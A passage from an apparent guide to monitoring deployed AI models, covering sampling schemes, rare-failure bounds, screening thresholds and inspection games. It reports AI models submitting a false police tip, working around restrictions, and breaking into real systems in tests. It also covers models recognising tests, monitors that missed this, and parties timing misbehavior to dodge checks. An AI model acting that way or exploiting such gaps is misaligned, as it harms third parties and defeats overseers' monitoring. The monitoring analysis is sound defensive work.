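When the sum is −W, the monitor skips W/μ observations, rounded up. To score a share β of the observations before any drift, the operator sets μ to about β/(1 − β) times the average amount the sum falls per scored observation in that period. For normally distributed scores measured from the baseline, that average is the reference value k, so the operator can set μ to k to score about half of the observations, or to k/3 to score about a quarter. Rounding up makes the true share somewhat lower.

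The table applies this to the daily flag counts from the alarm-rule example, plus two new counts at the end, with k = 1.5 flags, H = 15 and μ = 1.5. The true rate rises from 10% to 13% after check 6.

| Check | Flags in 100 replies | CUSUM | DE-CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.5 | skipped, −1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | skipped, 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | skipped, 0 |
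| 6 | 10 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 7 | 14 | 2.5 | skipped, 0 |
| 8 | 11 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 15 | 5.5 | skipped, 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 16 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 13 | 12.0 | 6.5 |
| 13 | 10 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 17 | 16.0 (alarm) | 10.5 |
| 15 | 14 | | 13.0 |
| 16 | 15 | | 16.5 (alarm) |

DE-CUSUM scores three of the six samples before the drift. It then misses two high counts, at checks 7 and 9, and raises its alarm two days later than CUSUM.

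The operator can recover part of this loss by lowering H. On the same data, the DE-CUSUM sum never exceeds the CUSUM sum, so its false alarms are rarer. When H is high, the DE-CUSUM's false-alarm rate is about the CUSUM's rate multiplied by the share of observations used. With half the observations, the operator could lower H from 15 to about 13 and still have no more false alarms than with the full CUSUM.

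With thresholds adjusted in this way, Banerjee and Veeravalli found that detecting a shift of 0.75 standard deviations took only slightly longer when DE-CUSUM used half the observations. When it used a quarter, the delay grew by about six observations. This added delay stays roughly constant as false alarms become rarer, so it matters less in schemes that are already slow because they allow few false alarms.

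The rule is worthwhile if the scoring it saves costs more than the added delay. Suppose the operator in the worked example runs a daily check of 1,000 replies, and each check costs $70. Skipping half of the checks saves about $12,800 a year. If the model drifts once a year and the drift does $500 of harm an hour, each extra day of delay in detecting it costs $12,000, so skipping loses money if it adds much more than a day. If people score all the replies at $2 each, skipping half of the checks saves $365,000 a year, which is worthwhile unless it adds about a month of delay.

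Both rules assume that the operator knows how scores will be distributed after the drift. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) gives a version that needs only the least favorable distribution, which for a rise in an average is usually the smallest rise worth detecting. The paper proves that, as false alarms become rarer, no rule with the same sampling budget has a shorter worst-case delay over the possible drifts.

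In one simulation, the rule was designed for a shift of half a standard deviation, but the true shift was twice as large. The rule used half the observations and detected the shift almost as fast as the version that used all of them. Another test used daily COVID-19 cases in two American counties, with artificial noise added to stand in for other infections. Both the rule and the full version raised an alarm within a week of when cases began to climb. Skipping observations at random also detected both outbreaks, and was notably quick in one county, so this test is weak evidence for the rule.

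### Checks triggered by events

Sometimes the operator learns of a possible change without scoring anything. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) recommends a new audit after a provider announces that it will withdraw a model (a deprecation notice) or redirect requests to another model, or after a change in the fingerprint that identifies the system behind an endpoint.

Facchini's November 2026 study tests how long a fairness audit remains valid. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. Language models decided how much to invest in a startup whose founder's name and university varied. The study used 216 founder profiles and repeated each 25 times, for 5,400 calls per model. This was enough to detect a change of about 0.1 standard deviations in the effect of an elite education between two audits. The audits in September 2025, September 2026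 and October 2026 used 248,400 calls in total.

Every model favored founders from elite universities on all three dates, but the first audit's measurements became outdated. A year later, two of the four original models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, GPT-4.1, kept its name but showed a different overall pattern of bias, although no single effect changed clearly under the strictest test. In DeepSeek's replacement model, the gap in the amounts that funded founders received fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, while the gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 percentage points to 33. Auditors who rechecked only the amounts would have seen what looked like an improvement.

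Providers' notices are an unreliable trigger for changing the sampling rate. Among the providers Facchini examined, stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. Google announced in its changelog on October 8, 2026 that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who looked only at the model's responses would not have known about the switch.

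A model's behavior may change without notice, so an operator who checks only after an announcement could miss the change. Between September and October 2026, the elite-education effect in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, while the model name in the responses stayed the same. Facchini repeated each model's audit only once, so the rise could be a real change or ordinary variation between runs.

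### A cheap test before an expensive audit

Operators can measure a model's fingerprint themselves, using the cheap tests that detect any change in the model, and run an audit only when the fingerprint changes. Suppose an audit costs about $1,500: $43 for 5,400 judged answers, $400 for people to reread 200 answers, and $1,040 for two days of staff time. If harmful drift occurs once a year and costs $50 an hour, and an audit always detects it, the square-root rule gives one audit every 30 days.

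An hourly test with border inputs adds only $2.20 a year in running costs, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, 8,760 tests a year would trigger about 88 unnecessary audits, costing over $130,000 in total. The operator can reduce this to less than one unnecessary audit a year by repeating the test a few hours after each alarm and auditing only if the second test also raises an alarm, provided the two tests' errors are independent.

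Suppose the hourly test detects 80% of harmful drifts within a day. The endpoint belongs to a low-cost host and changes 2.4 times a year, including harmless changes, and the provider sends one notice a year. Scheduled audits then need to catch only the other 20% of harmful drifts, so the best interval between audits increases to 67 days.

| | Scheduled audits only | Hourly test and audits |
|---|---|---|
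| Scheduled audits per year | 12.1 | 5.4 |
| Triggered audits per year | 0 | 4.3 |
| Cost of audits | $18,100 | $14,500 |
| Harm before detection | $18,100 | $9,100 |
| Cost of hourly tests | $0 | $2 |
| Total per year | $36,200 | $23,600 |

The combination saves about a third. The saving depends mainly on the share of harmful drifts that the cheap test can reveal, and it disappears if that share falls to about a third. A two-stage scheme therefore suits a customer who mostly fears unannounced changes by a provider. It suits an agent with memory less well, because the agent's behavior can drift while the underlying model stays the same.

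### Spending expert labels

Unusual inputs can also trigger a higher sampling rate. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2021) describes an early method for deciding when to pay an expert to label a case. The software computes an anomaly score, for example from a shift in the model's confidence, and ranks it against all earlier scores. The higher the rank, the more often it requests labels. The budget sets the highest labeling rate, and the largest error the operator will accept sets the lowest. If the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above some threshold, the software also requests fewer labels when accuracy is far from that threshold.

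A minimum rate is needed because anomaly scores can fail completely. If the correct answers change while the questions stay the same, as when a medical assistant's advice becomes outdated, the inputs show no sign of the change. Ginart and colleagues prove that a method that requests labels only after an anomaly can't guarantee any useful limit on its worst-case error.

The MLDEMON paper compared its method with labeling only when an anomaly is detected and with labeling at regular intervals. The tests used eight data streams, including spam, weather forecasts and photographs of people who increasingly wore masks. MLDEMON gave the best overall balance between the number of labels used and the accuracy of the estimates. The anomaly-only method usually did better than regular labeling but was sometimes much worse. MLDEMON's theoretical guarantees assume gradual drift, so they offer little protection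 against a sudden change from a faulty release.

A chatbot's operator could apply MLDEMON's idea by having people read a small random sample of conversations, and more when topics or the judge's confidence shift.

### When drift depends on the schedule

All of these methods save money by sampling less when results seem fine. This is safe only if drift is no more likely to begin, or to do harm, while sampling is reduced. A development team may unintentionally break that assumption by releasing its boldest changes after a run of good results, and a person or AI system with something to hide could deliberately misbehave when sampling is low.

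DE-CUSUM is especially vulnerable to drift timed to begin during a gap between checks, because unusually good behavior lengthens the gap. In the daily example, a sample with only two flags would lower the sum to −9.5 and cancel the next seven checks. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that Lorden's worst-case delay corresponds to an opponent who sees the same observations as the operator and chooses when the drift begins. By that measure, DE-CUSUM's delay can be infinite unless the sum has a lower limit.

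Banerjee and Veeravalli therefore put a floor on the sum. With a floor of −4.5 flags in the daily example, the operator never skips more than three checks in a row. The floor limits how long a lasting drift can go unnoticed, but an opponent who knows the schedule can still misbehave for three days and stop before the next check.

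## Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Fixed and adaptive schemes both depend on failures appearing among the scored interactions, and some failures are too rare to appear there often. Suppose an assistant handles a million interactions a day, and once a day it gives someone usable instructions for making a poison. An operator who scores 1,000 interactions a day has a 0.1% chance of including that one, so such a failure will appear in the sample about once every 1,000 days. If drift makes these failures ten times as common, one will still appear only about once every 100 days.

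### What a clean sample rules out

If a failure occurs with probability p, the chance that n independent interactions contain none is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a sample with no failures, the operator can set this chance to 5%, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

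| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples needed | Cost at $0.05 each | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $150 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $1,500 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $150,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $150 million | 8,000 years |

These figures assume a perfect judge. A judge that catches 77% of failures, like Kaplan's, raises the bound to 3/(0.77n), so ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes 3.9 million samples. The bound also applies to the average failure rate over the whole sampling period, and in eight years the operator will have replaced the model several times.

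Detecting a change takes even more data than setting a bound. The CUSUM in the worked example needs about 1,400 replies to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, and those replies contain about 28 failures. About the same number of failures is needed when failures are rarer, so detecting a rise from one to two in a million takes about 14 million scored replies, which would cost $700,000.

### Where average cost stops being a guide

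The cost model multiplies the extra harm per hour, M, by the hours of undetected drift. This works when harm comes in many small pieces. But suppose a failure costs $10 million, and drift raises its frequency from once in 1,000 days to once in 100. The average extra harm is then $90,000 a day, so M is $3,750 an hour, even though almost every hour costs nothing and a rare one costs $10 million.

With the worked example's checking costs and drift rate, samples of 1,000 and an alarm at a single failure, the short formula gives a check every two and a half minutes. The operator would score about 60% of all traffic, at a cost of $15 million a year. The average drift would still last 168 days before the alarm and cause 1.7 failures. Even a monitor that scores all traffic can detect a failure only after it happens, so if the first failure causes the whole loss, detecting it helps only by preventing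 a second.

Averages are also hard to estimate when a few losses dominate the total. Suppose the smallest loss is $1,000 and the chance of a loss above x dollars is (1,000/x)^1.1. The median loss is about $1,900 but the mean is $11,000, and the largest 1% of losses make up two thirds of the total. After 20 incidents, an operator has an 82% chance of having seen none from that top 1%, and the average so far will then typically be about $3,800. If the exponent were 1 or less, the mean would be infinite and the formula would have no answer.

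The model also doesn't hold when losses are irreversible, because it calculates a long-run average over many cycles, each of which ends with a repair and a fresh start. If a failure bankrupts a company or kills someone, there is no next cycle in which to make up the loss.

### A limit on risk

Another approach is to set the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure, say 1% a year, and choose the cheapest monitoring scheme that stays within that limit. This avoids having to estimate the catastrophe's cost, which is useful when estimates span several orders of magnitude. It also protects people whose losses don't appear in the company's accounts. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so if it minimizes its own expected cost, it treats a $10 billion disaster as no worse than a $1 billion one.

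The most serious objection is that nobody can check whether a system meets the limit. At 365 million interactions a year, a 1% annual risk means one failure in 36 billion interactions, and the rule of three would require about 300 years of traffic without a failure. The operator instead has to estimate the risk from its parts. If the assistant makes 365 dangerous attempts a year, a filter misses one in 100, and one missed attempt in 400 ends in disaster, the annual risk is 365 × 0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.9%. Each part is common enough to measure, or at least to argue about. However, this calculation assumes that the attempts a filter misses are no worse than the others. If they are ten times as likely to end in disaster, perhaps because the skill that makes them dangerous also makes them hard to recognize, the risk is about 9%. An operator who wants to meet the limit can easily choose the assumption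 that gives the lower risk.

A limit on risk also implies a dollar value for the harm, even if nobody states it. If cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% would cost $5 million a year and the operator declines, it has valued the catastrophe at less than about $550 million. Simpson and Keats's complaint about arbitrary statistical limits applies here too, because there is no better reason to choose 1% than 0.5% or 2%. A limit on one kind of harm can also rule out a medical assistant that prevents far more deaths than it causes.

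These are good reasons to state the implied price and to count the benefits before setting the limit. They don't justify the average-cost formula, which depends on the same unknown price and also on the assumption that losses average out. For irreversible harm, a limit is the better starting point, and the operator can still minimize cost among the schemes that meet it.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

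In 2026, Anthropic was late to discover a rare act by its model Claude Haiku 4.5. On the night of July 18, the company had the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On one of them, a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled someone matching the description near the street named on the page.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

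This was a single act during testing. There is no sign that the model's behavior had drifted, so a control chart would have had no shift to detect. The weakness was in Anthropic's instructions, which barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but not from sending a form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action. The cases found so far all had minimal real-world impact.

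Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. A model without web access can't send false tips, no matter how often it would otherwise send them, but the test is less realistic. For a deployed agent that has to use the web, the equivalent is to block only the most dangerous actions, such as submitting forms to the police without a person's approval.

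### Charting the gaps between failures

If the operator learns of every failure, it can chart the time between failures. Quality engineers use these time-between-events charts when the count in each sample would nearly always be zero. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of a gap shorter than t is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average gap.

If a model fails once a day on average, the chance that two consecutive failures are less than 3.9 minutes apart is 0.27%. An alarm triggered by gaps that short would give a false alarm about once a year. If the rate doubled to two failures a day, only one gap in 185 would be short enough to trigger the alarm, so detecting the change would take 93 days on average.

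A CUSUM of the gaps between failures does much better. To watch for a doubling from one failure a day to two, the operator lowers the sum by 1 for each day that passes, without letting it go below zero, and adds ln 2 (0.693) at each failure. With the decision limit of 6.63 from the worked example, the CUSUM detects the doubling in about two weeks and gives a false alarm roughly every eight years. When traffic varies, the operator should measure the gaps in interactions instead of days.

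The two weeks contain the same 28 failures as before. For a failure that normally happens once a year, detecting a doubling in its rate would take 14 years. The chart therefore suits failures that are rare per interaction but not rare per month, and that do limited harm each time.

The chart also depends on complete and prompt reports. If users report half of all failures and a new button makes reporting easier, the gaps between reports shorten even though the system hasn't changed. If each report arrives 72 days late, as Anthropic's discovery did in the Philadelphia case, the alarm will also be 72 days late.

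### Near-misses and other precursors

An operator can also chart a more common event that tends to precede the failure, such as a filter blocking a dangerous answer. Agents produce many such precursors. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of its cases as forms of "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. Most workarounds harm nobody, but this kind of behavior can lead to harm.

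The more common a precursor is, the fewer completions must be scored to detect a change in its rate. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and unauthorized data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. If the true rates equaled those upper limits, detecting a doubling would take about 140,000 scored completions for circumvention and 7 million for data transfers. At five cents per completion, scoring would cost about $7,000 for circumvention and $350,000 for data transfers.

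Monitoring a precursor in place of the failure itself is useful only if the two rise together, and recent evidence on this is mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. It traced the behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence to justify continuing. Anthropic had previously seen and published milder forms of both, but its audits before release had not shown that anything this severe could occur.

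The precursors had indicated the right kind of failure but not its severity. A rise in near-misses gives an operator reason to investigate, but a steady rate is much weaker evidence of safety, particularly after a change to the filter or permissions that normally stop near-misses from becoming failures.

### Stress tests

A stress test puts the model in a situation where failure is likely. Anthropic recreated elements of the four incidents as a test, including a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. By comparison, the four incidents occurred in seven runs, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

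At a failure rate of 30%, ordinary charts work again. With 100 runs per check, an alarm set three standard deviations above the baseline triggers at 44 failures, and a rise to 50% would trigger it about 90% of the time. The runs may be expensive, though, because the original incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model.

The 30% is harder to interpret for deployment, because no known factor converts a rate under stress into a rate in ordinary use, and the two need not rise and fall together. In Anthropic's test, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on real systems, or they might wrongly conclude that a real system is simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is also cautious about how far the results generalize.

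A stress test also covers only the situations someone has thought of. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. An automated search for prompts that cause failures covers more situations, but it can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by searching in the wrong place.

### Forecasts from extreme values

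Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate rare failures without having to observe one in ordinary sampling. They use the fact that a prompt which looks safe may still produce a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Much of the risk at large scale comes from the few prompts where it is highest, so they measure it for a small set of prompts and extrapolate the top of the range:

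1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either from the probabilities the model assigns to a specific harmful output or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

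The fourth step works because, for many distributions, extreme value theory predicts a nearly straight line at the top end. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then produce the failure 0.2% of the time, rising to 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million.

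The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sizes and models, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safe. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

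They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous, because many tiny probabilities add up. An operator who looks only for a prompt that reliably makes the model fail would miss this risk.

The operator could repeat the measurement at each check and chart the forecast, as Jones and colleagues suggest. Judging 100 sampled answers to each of 1,000 prompts costs $500 at half a cent per answer, not counting the cost of generating the answers. The measurement is much cheaper if the provider returns log-probabilities.

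The tests of these forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, but a year of the assistant's traffic is more than five orders of magnitude larger than a 1,000-prompt sample. The forecasts also depend on deployment prompts resembling the test prompts. Repeating the measurement could therefore reveal a change in the model's weights, but it could reveal a new group of users with more dangerous questions only if the operator keeps drawing fresh prompts from live traffic.

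### Screening every interaction

The remaining option is to screen all one million daily interactions rather than a sample. This collects three million observations in three days instead of eight years. But if the screen wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless interactions, it produces 1,000 false flags a day for one true case. At $2 per human review, checking them costs $730,000 a year.

A second screen can reduce the number of false flags. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first screen's, about one false flag a day remains. Anthropic used two stages to search for incidents like the four break-ins. The first stage searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude's review, the more expensive stage, covered only those. The search found the same four incidents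 again.

The second stage can find failures only in what the first stage selects. An earlier, narrower search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests that Anthropic believed could have had internet access. It left out a set that also had access, and so missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January 2026 and was found only in August.

Screens that rely on the same evidence can also make the same mistake. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reading models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitors also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Its live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behavior reliably. A second screen should therefore use different evidence from the first, such as actions instead of reasoning, especially if a model or user is trying to mislead the screen.

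If a failure can't be undone, the screen has to act before the harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a screen for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Setting a screen's threshold

A stricter threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more failures. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, chooses between thresholds with a cost model:

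cost per interaction = p × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × FPR × cost of a false flag

Here p is the failure rate, TPR is the share of failures that the screen catches, and FPR is the share of harmless interactions that it flags. Munigety's example is a system that drafts replies to customers and sometimes addresses the wrong person. A monitor reads the model's internal activity and sends suspicious drafts to a senior agent. Errors occur in 2% of drafts. A missed error costs $50, and a false flag costs $0.42 (30 seconds of the agent's time). Without a monitor, errors cost $1,000 per 1,000 drafts. The best threshold catches 99% of the errors and reduces the cost to $8.96.

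The costs are assumed, and the model, GPT-2 small, is tiny by current standards. More importantly, a failure that occurs 2% of the time isn't rare. The next table applies the same formula to the assistant when it fails once in a million interactions. The catch rates and false-flag rates are invented but plausible, and each false flag still costs $0.42.

| Threshold | Failures caught | False flags per day | Review cost per day | Cheapest choice if a failure costs |
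|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 0% | 0 | $0 | Less than $60 |
| Strict | 70% | 100 | $42 | $60 to $1,500 |
| Medium | 95% | 1,000 | $420 | $1,500 to $94,500 |
| Loose | 99% | 10,000 | $4,200 | More than $94,500 |

At Munigety's $50 per error, screening is not worthwhile, although it easily was when 2% of drafts were wrong. If a failure costs millions, even 10,000 false flags a day are worth reviewing. If the operator has set a limit on risk, that limit determines what share of failures the screen may miss, and the formula only helps to find the cheapest screen that meets it.

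Before trusting such a table, the operator has to measure the false-flag rate, and the rule of three applies here as well. Munigety calibrated each monitor on 200 harmless prompts. Even with no false flags among 200, the true rate could be 1.5%, or 15,000 false flags a day at a million interactions. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 harmless examples without a false flag. These examples should come from live traffic, because the rate in Munigety's tests rose from about 1% to 3% or 4% when the wording of the prompts changed. Harmless traffic is plentiful, so the examples are easy to collect. Measuring the share of failures caught is much harder, since the operator may have only a handful of real failures and must rely on staged examples for the rest.

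## Inspecting a party that can time its misbehavior

A company or person that gains from misbehaving may be able to guess when the next check is due, and an AI model may be able to recognize a test. The number of checks can then matter less than what the inspected party can find out about them.

### Who the opponent is

| Opponent | What it can observe | Whether a penalty can deter it |
|---|---|---|
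| A provider that serves a cheaper model than it advertises | Every request, including the account, timing and wording of each probe | Yes, through refunds and lost contracts |
| A firm that reports on itself | The audit dates, the statistics that count, and all its own data | Yes, if the fine is large compared with the gain |
| A user who seeks harmful help | The assistant's replies and any block on the account | Barely, if a new account is free |
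| A model that can tell tests from use | The text of its input, and whatever its tools and memory contain | Only through further training |

The provider is well placed to cheat because every probe passes through its servers. It can answer anything that looks like a test with the advertised model and everything else with the cheaper one. The reporting firm knows the audit calendar and decides what data the auditor gets. A user knows much less, since an operator can score a conversation without leaving any sign. The model usually has no information about the schedule, but it receives every probe as input.

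Patience helps all four, because a party that changes slowly enough can hide inside an updated baseline.

### Fixed and random checks at the same average rate

Suppose an operator checks once every h hours on average, and a drift begins at a random moment. The average wait until the next check is h/2 if the interval is fixed, but h if the checks are memoryless, meaning that the chance of a check in the next hour is always the same. The wait doubles because memoryless gaps vary so much in length. Their mean square is 2h², so the formula used for the two-interval scheme gives 2h²/(2h) = h.

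For accidental drift, then, random checks are worse than fixed ones. They are worthwhile only when the inspected party can time its violations to avoid scheduled checks. A violation that lasts h/4 and begins just after a known check always goes undetected under a fixed schedule, but memoryless checks catch it with probability 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22%. The table assumes that a check always recognizes a violation in progress.

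| Length of violation | Fixed schedule, random start | Fixed schedule, start just after a check | Memoryless checks, any start |
|---|---|---|---|
| h/4 | 25% | 0% | 22% |
| h/2 | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| 3h/4 | 75% | 0% | 53% |
| 2h | 100% | 100% | 86% |

Memoryless checks protect against an opponent who can see each check happen. In the worked example, they raise the yearly cost of accidental drift from $45,800 to about $53,400, even after the operator shortens the average interval between checks to 28 hours.

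If the opponent can't see the checks, a cheaper plan is to divide time into periods of length h and check once in each, at a random moment. The next check then comes an average of only 0.58h after accidental drift begins, and the yearly cost rises by about $700. The chance of catching a violation that lasts h/4 is 23% to 25%, slightly better than with memoryless checks. But an opponent who notices a check early in a period knows there won't be another until the next period. The plan therefore suits scored samples of live traffic, which the opponent can't see. A provider can see probes, and everyone can see an on-site inspection, so those need memoryless timing.

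Schedulers can make realistic inspection plans with memoryless timing, meaning that the time since the last visit doesn't help predict the next one. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a method that schedules visits for five inspectors at an average rate of one every five days and rejects any plan whose gaps between visits to a site depart too far from the memoryless pattern.

Evidence from fish markets suggests that people learn inspection schedules. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment in which inspectors enforced a ban on selling hake. Their visits were frequent or rare, and predictable or unpredictable, depending on the market. Mystery shoppers recorded what the vendors did. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination. In the predictable markets, the share of vendors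 who froze their fish also rose, from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second. More checks on a regular schedule gave vendors more chances to learn it, and an AI provider that receives the same probe every hour has far more chances than they did.

Surprise checks take almost no effort when software sends the probes, but they are burdensome when people inspect a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of timing visits by outside evaluators to AI developers. Fixed dates give a developer time to curate documents or influence how staff behave. Reviews triggered by events, such as a large jump in a model's abilities, depend on the developer to report the event. Unannounced visits avoid both problems, and inspectors already use them for nuclear safeguards and drug factories. But a developer may need time to vet the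 visitors and arrange supervision, and may have to pause a large training run.

Charnock and colleagues prefer to have evaluators present all the time, like the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants, with periodic visits as a stopgap. Constant presence removes the gaps between checks, though evaluators who spend years with a company may lose their independence. Surprise inspections add little over announced ones when the evidence is hard to alter at short notice.

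### Dresher's inspection game

An inspector with few visits has to decide when to use them. The mathematician Melvin Dresher modeled this problem in the early 1960s for arms-control treaties. In his game, an inspector has m inspections for n periods. The other side, called the inspectee, can violate the treaty once and can count the inspector's visits. If they choose the same period, the inspector wins 1 point. If the violation succeeds, the inspector loses 1 point. If there is no violation, nobody scores.

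With two periods and one inspection, the inspector's results depend on what both sides do in period 1:

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | −1 (no inspection remains, so a violation in period 2 is safe) | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 (an inspection in period 2 is certain) | −1 |

Both sides need to be unpredictable. If the inspector always checks in period 1, the inspectee violates in period 2, and if the inspector always waits, the inspectee violates in period 1. The inspector therefore checks in period 1 with a probability p that makes the inspectee's expected payoff the same whether it complies or violates in that period. The inspector's expected payoff is −p if the inspectee complies in period 1 and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if it violates. These are equal at p = 1/3. By the same reasoning, the inspectee violates in period 1 with probability 1/3,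 and the inspector loses 1/3 of a point on average.

The inspector therefore holds the inspection back two times out of three. An unused inspection keeps the inspectee honest, and a spent one doesn't.

von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends the game to several violations with different rewards. The example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the last one completes a bomb. If b is the penalty as a multiple of the gain, the inspector should check in the current period with probability

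p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m

and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. Suppose an auditor has four inspections for 12 months, and the firm plans one violation.

| Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Chance of an inspection in month 1 | Firm's expected gain, as a share of a successful violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
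| 1 | 29% | 42% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% |

Without a penalty, the auditor is equally likely to inspect any set of four months. A heavy penalty leads the auditor to save inspections for later, because the possibility of a visit provides most of the deterrence.

The formula doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee plans or has already committed. This helps because inspectors usually can't learn what happened in periods they didn't inspect. Von Stengel proves that this independence holds only if the penalty is proportional to the gain.

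The inspector does better by committing to the random plan in advance. Suppose that even a caught violation costs the inspector half a point, because it shows that the treaty has failed, while the inspectee still loses 1. Without commitment in the two-period game, the inspectee violates in period 1 with probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 0.67 on average. With commitment, the inspector uses the same 1/3 chance of checking, but the inspectee complies as long as an inspection remains. The loss falls to 0.33. (At exactly 1/3 the inspectee is indifferent, so the inspector would check very slightly more often.)

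The inspector must commit to a plan in advance because an inspector who expects compliance would prefer to skip the visit, and an inspectee who foresees this has no reason to comply. The inspectee must also be able to verify that the plan is binding. An auditor could publish the rule for scheduling inspections along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the random numbers it uses, then reveal the numbers afterward. This would keep the inspection times unpredictable while letting anyone check later that the auditor had followed the plan.

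If the number of inspections is fixed, the inspectee can violate safely once they run out, even if the inspector commits to a strategy in advance. With four inspections and a penalty equal to the gain, the inspections run out before the final month 42% of the time. An operator can avoid this by checking each period independently with the same probability and budgeting for the average number of checks.

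### When a penalty deters

A simpler calculation gives the least checking that makes misbehavior unprofitable. Let q be the chance of an inspection, d the chance that an inspection detects the violation, g the gain from an undetected violation and L the penalty for a detected one. A violator keeps g with probability 1 − qd and pays L with probability qd, so violating doesn't pay if

(1 − qd)g − qdL ≤ 0, which means q ≥ g / (d(g + L)).

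In *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), the same threshold is the equilibrium inspection rate in a game between an inspector and a potential offender.

Suppose a reseller would save $2,000 a month by serving a customer a cheaper model, and would lose $18,000 in refunds and future business if caught. If the customer's test detects the substitution 90% of the time, q must be at least 2,000/(0.9 × 20,000) = 11% a month. One random check every nine months is enough, which is far less than the customer would need to detect an accidental change promptly. The threshold is much higher when the penalty is small or the test is weak:

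| Detection chance d | Penalty equal to the gain | 10 times the gain | 100 times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 10% | Impossible | 91% | 9.9% |

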